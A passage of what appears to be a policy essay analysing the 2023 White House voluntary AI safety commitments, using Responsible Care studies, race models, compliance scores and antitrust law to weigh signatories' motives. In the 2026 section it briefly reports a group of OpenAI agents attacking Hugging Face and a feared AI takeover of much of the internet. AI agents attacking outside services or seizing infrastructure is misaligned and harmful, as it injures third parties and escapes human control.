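1. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
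2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry that year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that amount.
3. They combined the facilities into a score for each firm and compared the yearly changes for members and non-members.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that polluting firms gain most from the cover a programme provides, because outsiders find it harder to identify them when every company follows the same code on paper.

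The study found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly. In stricter models, which remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant, but they could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

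Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A Responsible Care member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining, even though companies outside the programme had improved at least as fast. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

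Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by other firms. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 a year for every 100 plants.

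Concern for reputation could explain both results. An explosion makes the news the same day and hurts the whole industry, while routine emissions are recorded in a government database. But an accident also injures a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, so members had other reasons to focus on preventing accidents.

Barnett and King looked for the reputational benefit in share prices. They measured how far the share prices of other chemical firms differed from expected levels over the five days following each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000.

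| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After the creation of Responsible Care | Negligible |

Once the programme existed, an accident at a member firm did less harm to other companies' share prices. Barnett and King think this was because members had become more open, giving tours of their plants and providing information quickly after an accident. Members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so companies could benefit without joining.

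Responsible Care therefore seems to have improved the industry's reputation without making its members pollute less than they otherwise would have. The effects on share prices were small and may be partly due to something else that changed around 1990, though Barnett and King checked whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it.

In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by saying it had replaced its old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, 16 years after the programme began. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties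 to check compliance. The White House commitments had some of that pressure behind them at first, but never had third-party checks.

### Looking for a return in AI

A search found no studies of how share prices moved around 21 July 2023, when the first seven companies signed. Such a study would be hard to do well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had no publicly traded shares. Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft did, but they are so large that promises about future models would barely affect their value. Barnett and King excluded accidents that coincided with other important news about the company, which would be hard to do here because companies this large are in the news almost every day.

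Investor commentary is a poor substitute for direct evidence of commercial return. When Nvidia signed the White House commitments in September, InvestorPlace published *Nvidia’s White House AI Safety Pledge Means Nothing for NVDA Stock Investors*. That may well have been right about Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, but we can't infer much from it about a company whose main product is a chatbot.

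Surveys could show whether the pledges increased trust only if they covered both signatories and other developers, before and after the announcement. A single survey showing that people distrust AI companies would not show whether the pledges had reduced that distrust.

Purchasing rules would be more direct evidence. Signing would clearly have had commercial value if a government tender gave extra points to signatories, or if a bank wrote one of the pledges into its contract with a developer. King says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that self-governance will realise its potential only if stakeholders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. Without evidence of such rewards, any estimate of the commercial return on the White House commitments is guesswork.

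The companies did want people to know they were complying. At least eight of the sixteen signatories published material about how they were meeting the commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. Some overstated their compliance. Meta said that publicly available material about its models fulfilled its pledge to share information. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better, publishing a web page that matched each of its commitments to specific actions.

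### Which pledges the companies kept

Wang and colleagues' scores, which averaged 53% across the sixteen signatories, can be used to test whether companies kept the visible pledges better than the invisible ones. A company got a point for each of the 30 indicators that its own publications showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

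| Pledge | Average score | Can outsiders see whether a company keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Yes |
| Public reporting | 64% | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Partly |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | Partly |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only if the company publishes the results |
| Helping with society's great challenges | 35% | Mostly |
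| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Yes |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Hardly |

The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights. The average in its summary is 17%, with Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. But its detailed tables give Palantir all three available points, which raises the average to 23%. Either figure is the lowest average among the eight commitments.

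The table appears to support the idea that companies were seeking a good reputation, since the two highest scores are for visible pledges and the lowest is for the least visible. However, the 92% is inflated because half of the signatories made no models that produce images or sound, and most of them got full scores because they had nothing to mark. The average for the eight companies that did make such models was still high, at 84%.

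Eight companies scored zero for rewarding people who report flaws. This is harder to explain, because a bounty works only if researchers know about it, which gives a company good reason to publicise one. No company got the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI either, though this would have been inexpensive and good publicity. A company concerned only with looking responsible would have had reason to do both.

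Commercial advantage explains the details better than visibility does. All sixteen companies published information about what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that earned the point. Outsiders can see both kinds of report equally well. A report on capabilities also helps sell the product, and Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage it, whereas a safety evaluation may put customers off. Bounties carry a similar risk because they invite outsiders to look for embarrassing faults.

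Signatories also did better on the easier steps of the information-sharing pledge than on the demanding ones. All of them got the point for joining a forum, since they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven got the point for a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got one for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Companies that wanted credit for little effort would be expected to score this way, but the scores could also mean that the harder steps take longer.

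The scores cannot show whether the companies kept their visible pledges better than their invisible ones. They measure disclosure, so the visible pledges were bound to score higher even if the companies kept them all equally well.

But the need to keep security measures secret doesn't justify complete silence. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met every indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have said more. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats without revealing how to evade it, though some signatories had few weights to protect.

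A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also lack a baseline, so they don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Such figures can mislead on their own. In the chemical industry, members of Responsible Care became cleaner, but companies outside it did so at least as fast.

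A better study would apply the same 30 indicators to the companies' public documents from before July 2023, and to developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. If the signatories' scores rose more than the others', the pledges probably changed what companies did, or at least what they disclosed.

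## Restraining a race among laboratories

A laboratory may want to be careful but believe that caution could hurt its business and achieve little unless its rivals are careful too. If it spends three extra months testing a model, a rival that skips the tests can take its customers, and the public gets an untested model anyway. This gives the laboratory a reason to want a law that applies to its competitors.

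If every laboratory reasons this way, the result is a safety race. Whether a voluntary pledge can stop that race depends on what a laboratory would gain by breaking the pledge.

### Two games

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The invented numbers below stand for everything a laboratory cares about, including profit and avoiding disasters.

| What the laboratories do | First game | Second game |
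|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 each | 5 each |
| Both rush | 2 each | 2 each |
| One rushes alone | 5 for the rusher, 1 for the other | 4 for the rusher, 1 for the other |

The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A laboratory gets more by rushing, whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Exchanging pledges beforehand doesn't change these payoffs, so each laboratory still does better by breaking its pledge.

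If a regulator takes 2 from any laboratory that breaks its pledge, a lone rusher ends up with 3, less than the 4 it would get by being careful. A laboratory that rushes alongside its rival gets 0, less than the 1 from being careful. Both are therefore careful, and the threat of a penalty leaves each better off by 2. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every breach. If it caught only 40% of them, a penalty of 2 would take an average of 0.8 from a rusher, less than the 1 it gains by rushing, so both laboratories would rush again.

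In the second game, known as a Stag Hunt, a lone rusher gets only 4, so each laboratory prefers to be careful as long as the other is. If a laboratory thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being careful, being careful is worth 3.4 on average and rushing 3.2. If it puts the chance at 40%, being careful is worth 2.6 and rushing 2.8. A pledge without a penalty can therefore work if it makes each laboratory think the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. In the first game, this confidence doesn't help, because rushing is better by 1 however much a laboratory trusts its rival.

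A laboratory that fears a catastrophe will value winning with a rushed model less, so it is more likely to have the payoffs of the second game. But one laboratory with the payoffs of the first game is enough to start a race. It will rush whatever its rival does, and a fearful rival that knows this will rush too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. An executive who fears the technology but doubts that competitors do therefore has good reason to want penalties that apply to every laboratory.

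### What researchers have modelled

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger created when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' "enmity" ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

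A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It keeps cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, they balance when

safety = maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is above 1, the teams take full precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when the maximum skill is 1.

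| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams know one another's skill. If everyone knows the ranking, the most skilled team always wins, and its precautions depend on how far ahead it is. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team produces a safety level of only 0.3.

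The model assumes a race with one finish line, in which the first team across takes the prize and only the winner can cause a disaster. Competition between AI companies has looked more like a long series of releases. The model also implies that fewer competitors are better, which is a reason to encourage teams to merge. A leading company could use that argument to defend a licence that kept newcomers out, so a company can ask for the same rule whether it wants to restrain a race or raise its rivals' costs.

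OpenAI's own researchers analysed the problem four years before Altman testified. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could make companies invest less in safety than they themselves would like. They identified five things that make a company more likely to be careful:

- it trusts the others to be careful;
- it gains a lot if everyone is careful;
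- it loses little if it is careful and a rival isn't;
- it gains little by rushing while others are careful;
- it loses a lot if everyone rushes.

A pledge mainly affects the first of these, and a penalty the fourth. Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but conceded that it may not, since a later company can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also treated companies as if they cared only about profit, which they thought untrue, because they wanted to examine a bad case.

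Drug companies also gain by being early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have raised the "bottom" to an acceptable level. They also compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. People generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

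OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) presented the paper to the public and repeated its warning about underinvestment. OpenAI was making this argument more than three years before it released ChatGPT, so it didn't invent the argument for the Senate. In 2018 it had also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, though OpenAI would presumably decide which projects qualified.

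In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether punishing only those who break a pledge could work better than punishing everyone who takes risks. In their model, two developers race for a prize over many rounds. Careful developers give up some of their payoff in every round, while risk-takers give up nothing and move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

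The result depends on the chance of disaster. If taking risks makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, their formulas give three ranges:

| Chance of disaster from taking risks | What is best for the two developers together | What competition leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Taking risks |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Taking risks |
| Above 78% | Being careful | Being careful |

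Only the middle range of risk needs enforcement, but a regulator may not know the chance of disaster until it is too late. If it punishes all risk-taking, it may also suppress innovation that is worthwhile in the model. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and punish only those that break the pledge. A developer that refuses to pledge goes unpunished, but it loses the benefit of a careful rival, because developers willing to pledge act safely only if their rival pledges too. In the simulations, this reduced unsafe behaviour across most of the middle range without suppressing risk-taking where the danger was low. When punishment took a lot of resources relative to the harm it did to the punished developer, some developers still made pledges and broke them.

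This is a better argument for voluntary commitments than most of their defenders offered in 2023, but it has a serious weakness in that the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. In the model, a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings and harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of one can count as acceptable. If the model included harm to the public, caution would be best at much lower levels of risk, and unconditional penalties would look better.

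### What the pledges of July 2023 could do

The White House commitments could have helped restrain a race mainly by making the companies more confident in one another. Each laboratory learned that its main rivals had made the same promises on the same day. It could later read their reports on new models, and four of the companies soon formed the Frontier Model Forum, where they could compare practices. If the companies faced the payoffs of the second game, this might have been enough to restrain them.

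The reports had two drawbacks as a way of building confidence. Companies published them when they released a model, but a laboratory worried about a race wants to know what its rivals are doing during training. The reports also mixed information about precautions, which Askell and colleagues expect to build trust, with information about capabilities, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Wang and colleagues found that far more signatories described their models' capabilities than published adequate safety evaluations.

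As broker, the government helped in ways the companies would have found hard to manage themselves. Officials could ask every laboratory for the same promise at once, so none had to go first and hope the others would follow. They published the signatories' names, which made it obvious if a major developer stayed out. They could also raise the possibility of a law, which a rival could not credibly threaten.

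But the pledges lacked the monitoring and penalties that the first game requires. A company that secretly cut its testing short was unlikely to be caught, and the chance of a consumer-protection case was a weak deterrent. The pledges also didn't apply to developers that stayed out, such as xAI and Mistral, so two laboratories could both keep their agreement and still lose to a third that never joined. The reckless companies that a careful signatory had most reason to fear may also have been the least likely to sign.

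Unlike the pledges that Han and colleagues studied, the July commitments also had no sanctions for developers that broke them and no provision letting a developer stop being careful if the other side refused to pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and says that voluntary laboratory commitments have the weakest institutional design. It includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

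### Why the companies could not simply agree to slow down

Competition law made it risky for the laboratories to agree among themselves to slow the race. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

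According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. The firm wrote this in 2026, but the cases it relies on date from 1918 to 2018, so the risk was much the same when the companies met at the White House. Good intentions would not necessarily have protected them. In one of those cases, from 1978, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

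Holland & Knight suggest that a court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The July commitments resemble the second promise, since they cover testing, security and disclosure but not delaying a model. Competition law may be one reason they leave out delays, although the companies may not have wanted to delay anything.

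Courts have good reason for their suspicion. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem. Two shops that keep undercutting each other would both be better off if they stopped, and the numbers in the first game could apply to them as well as to two laboratories. But customers benefit from the price war. AI companies that slow down together may prevent a disaster, but they may also save billions on chips and face less pressure to improve their products. A company's wish for everyone to slow down therefore doesn't prove that it is concerned about safety.

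A law passed by Congress avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey it are not making an agreement with one another. A laboratory that sincerely wants restraint therefore has another reason to ask for regulation, which is consistent with the requests for licences and mandatory tests in 2023.

### Whether the companies wanted a slower race

A laboratory that asked for regulation because it feared a race should have kept asking for rules that bound its rivals. In 2025, OpenAI instead proposed voluntary federal testing, which a careless competitor could have skipped.

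The companies' leaders also did not want to slow AI development in 2023. When he testified in May, Altman rejected the proposed six-month pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made "little sense back then" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, though also convenient for a company that spent those years building ever more powerful models.

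If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic wanted in 2023 to keep competition from weakening precautions, not to slow development. It might have wanted every laboratory to test for biological dangers and guard its model weights while still developing models as fast as it could. The pledges fit that aim fairly well, but they fit badly with the idea that the signatories were looking for a way to slow down together.

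Anthropic nevertheless promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relied more on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports.

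The change makes sense in the first game, where a laboratory that is careful alone gets the worst result. It also matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team takes full precautions when it is far ahead and cuts them when a rival is close. But in that model, this behaviour is what makes the race dangerous. If every company is cautious only when it has a large lead, none will pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

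A less charitable reading is that Anthropic kept an impressive promise for as long as it had little to lose by doing so. Keeping the promise would have been strong evidence of concern if the company had lost a lead as a result. Once the promise no longer held, outsiders could best judge Anthropic's sincerity by whether it worked for a rule that bound both itself and its rivals.

### The calls to coordinate in 2026

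In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a summary by the writer Amee Vanderpool, it described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories were describing the first game as participants and asking for an authority that could change its payoffs.

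Amodei made a similar argument on 12 September in the essay that took up the letter's title. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to continue training models, but slowly enough that safety work could keep up and outsiders could confirm that it had.

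His plan dealt with most of what the pledges of 2023 had lacked:

| Missing in July 2023 | What Amodei proposed in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's |
| Binding limits | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of development across democratic countries, with government help |
| Companies and countries outside the agreement | Regulation of all frontier companies in the United States, and talks with authoritarian governments |

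Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. An evaluator with that much access could expose a company that broke its word, so a company planning to cheat would hesitate to invite one. How strongly the commitment indicates good faith depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The contract is a substantial expense for Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

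The other companies responded quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse but leave the race inside the laboratories largely unchanged. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the plan within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected common standards.

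Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each reaction makes the other more likely, since neither government has a reason to restrain its own companies if it expects the other's to go ahead.

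Critics objected that Anthropic would gain commercially from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. Altman's agreement counts somewhat against this explanation, because a rival that had fallen behind would not normally help the leader stay ahead. But OpenAI was still far ahead of most other developers, so both companies could have gained from a rule that stopped the rest from catching up. Slowing down without such a rule would have given the others a chance to do so.

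The competition-law problem arose almost immediately. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination might need a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later OpenAI confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and it need not, because competitors can break the Sherman Act for sincere reasons.

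The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw the request as the companies' attempt to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Asking for an exemption is weaker evidence that a company wants to restrain the race than asking for regulation would be. An exemption would let the companies agree on limits and choose the terms, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to slow down. A law could impose the same limits on every developer, including those that refused to cooperate. Amodei wrote that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method. A company that mainly feared the race should therefore prefer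 such a law, even if its limits were stricter than the companies would have chosen.

The rapid progress that makes Amodei want coordination may also make it harder to achieve. When competitors deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to keep its word now so that the others will keep theirs later. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress would weaken this incentive, because a company might gain so much from a single advance that it would no longer need its rivals' trust. If AI systems are starting to build their own successors, each laboratory has more to fear from a race but also more to gain by cheating on an agreement to slow it.

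## Why different companies signed

The sixteen signatories included a chip designer, a maker of photo-editing software and a chatbot start-up founded only the year before, and they probably did not all sign for the same reason. They could accept the same text partly because it avoided the promises that would have hurt some of their businesses most. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that the July pledges did not cover jobs, market competition, the environmental resources needed to build models, or the copyrighted work used to train them. A strict promise on copyright might have deterred OpenAI, and one on competition might have deterred Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, said in the same article that a wider public debate would raise issues companies "almost certainly won't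 voluntarily commit to", because these might affect their business models.

Some companies still had to do more than others to keep the remaining promises. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo "in some cases", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

### Meta and open weights

On 18 July 2023, three days before the signing, Meta released its language model Llama 2 and let the public download the weights. Meta (2023) announced that the model was free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. OpenAI had moved away from open release that spring. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called the earlier practice "wrong" and "not wise" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*).

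A pledge to protect model weights could have stopped Meta from publishing its own, but the wording allowed it to continue. The heading in the White House text refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", while the paragraph below it covers only "unreleased" weights of models within scope. On the natural reading, weights are unreleased until the company publishes them, even if customers can already use the model through the company's servers. Meta would have to guard the weights of a powerful new model while building it, but could then publish them at any time. The text also says that secure storage should reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release", which means a theft or a leak, not a release that Meta's managers approved.

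Within a few months, the weights of Meta's original LLaMA leaked and the company chose to publish Llama 2. The pledge was meant to prevent such leaks, but it would have allowed Meta to publish even a model far more powerful than GPT-4.

The pledge treats weights as a company's property, which the company is free to give away. A pledge meant only to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them would also have needed to specify when a company should not publish its weights.

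Meta's executives publicly played down fears about AI. In June its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and said the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. On 19 July Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that many of the warnings concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing were "quite stupid" in many ways. He was still taking this line in November, when Fortune (2023) reported that he largely downplayed both the risks and the capabilities of AI.

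Meta therefore probably didn't sign out of fear of a catastrophe, but that doesn't make its signature dishonest. Clegg was talking about existing models, and the pledges on particular models covered only future ones. Two days after he said that models able to reproduce themselves did not exist, Meta agreed to test its future models for that ability. A company can reasonably agree to look for something it doesn't expect to find, and if it is right, the promise requires little more than the test.

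Meta had more to gain from the precedent. In his statement on the day of the signing, which FedScoop published, Clegg said the commitments would "create a model for other governments to follow". The commitments let developers publish their models' weights, so if other governments copied them, Meta could keep publishing its own. Not signing would have made Meta the most conspicuous absentee in the week it released Llama 2, when critics were already warning that criminals could use such models.

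Signing also didn't commit Meta to supporting a law. LeCun blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading developers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. For a company with that view, a voluntary pledge was much better than the licences that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted, so a wish to forestall regulation fits Meta better than it fits either of them. Meta kept publishing the weights of new Llama models in 2024, the year it joined the Frontier Model Forum.

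### Amazon

Amazon's cloud business sold access to its own Titan models and to models from other developers, including Anthropic. Amazon could earn money from AI without having the best model, as long as businesses were willing to use AI. A scandal at one of its suppliers could have made customers hesitate to use it, which gave Amazon a reason to want other developers to be careful.

Signing required little of Amazon at first, because it had no model stronger than GPT-4 and most of the pledges would not apply until it built one. The text doesn't specify whether a cloud company has to test a model that it only resells. If only the developer has to test it, Amazon could leave the testing of Anthropic's models to Anthropic, which had signed the same pledges.

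Signing put Amazon in flattering company. The scope clause lists Amazon's Titan with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the industry's frontier, but doesn't mention Llama 2 or any Inflection model. Microsoft and Google, Amazon's main competitors in cloud computing, also signed. If Amazon had not, Microsoft's and Google's salespeople could have pointed that out to nervous customers.

Amazon sent Adam Selipsky, the head of its cloud business, to the White House, while Google and Meta sent their presidents of global affairs. Selipsky's presence is consistent with a commercial motive, but he was also the obvious person to send because his division sold the models. FedScoop published statements from Google, Meta and Microsoft but none from Amazon, so the argument about Amazon's motives is based almost entirely on the company's business.

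### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in early 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. When the company signed, its chatbot Pi, designed to be a kind and supportive companion, had been available for about two months. Inflection had just raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023) put its valuation at $4 billion.

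The pledges could have become a real burden for Inflection. It was assembling a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, which it said could perform 22 billion billion operations a second. At full speed, the cluster would take about 53 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold President Biden later set, though an actual training run would take considerably longer. Inflection could therefore hope to build a model that the pledges covered. It had only about 70 employees the following March, so testing and security would have taken a larger share of its staff's time than of Google's.

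Suleyman gave his reasons on the day, in comments quoted by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. He said it was "a big deal to bring all the labs together", because the field was "supercompetitive" and the companies "wouldn't come together under other circumstances". He also called it "a pretty significant commitment" to have testers try to break Inflection's models and share their methods with other developers. Those developers could use the methods to fix their own models, but they would also learn where Inflection's were weak.

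Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) made the case in much more alarming terms, warning that without real guardrails and new technical advances, an AI might surpass people at every cognitive task in the next decade. It called the pledges "a small but positive first step", and Inflection hoped they would lead to comprehensive regulation. The company also wanted a law to keep AI and chatbots out of elections. Such a law would have restricted its own product, a companion chatbot, though Inflection did little business in electioneering.

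Inflection had an obvious commercial reason to sign. It was the youngest and smallest of the seven companies, and the White House gave it the same prominence as Google and Microsoft. Suleyman's later remarks suggest that the company had little reason to sign as a way of preventing a law, because he didn't expect one. *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* (Gordon, 2023) reported that, in an interview published on 1 September, he called the chance of Congress passing a law "very low".

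In the same interview, Suleyman proposed that the United States require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign "at least the voluntary commitments". Nearly every developer needed those chips to train a large model, so the rule could have reached foreign companies that American law did not otherwise cover. It would have forced them to sign, but the pledges included no monitoring to make them comply. Inflection had already signed, so the rule would have raised costs only for developers that had not. Suleyman may have wanted to restrain a race, to burden competitors or both. But he also said that buyers should probably have to promise more than the existing commitments, and a stricter requirement would have applied to Inflection too.

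Inflection did some of what it had promised. Its later statement, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, says the company hired outside experts to test its models, including mental health professionals who checked how the models handled difficult conversations. The company also investigated whether the models posed a biosecurity risk.

Inflection barely lasted long enough for anyone to judge how it kept the rest of its pledges. On 19 March 2024, eight months after the signing, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. The British competition authority understood that they made up almost the whole team. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), citing one unnamed source, reported that Microsoft would pay $650 million, largely to license Inflection's software. The staff moved from one signatory to another, but the pledges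 have no provision for a company that hands its team and technology to someone else. Wang and colleagues note that when MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories that summer how they had kept their promises, only Inflection did not reply.

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the British CMA's decision on the deal, also casts some doubt on the commercial value of signing. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits to chatbot websites in Britain and couldn't increase or sustain its number of users. None of the potential business customers that had considered Inflection's models identified any feature that made them more attractive than those of more established competitors. The decision doesn't record whether anyone asked these customers about safety pledges, but signing the White House commitments wasn't enough to persuade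 them to choose Inflection.

### Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

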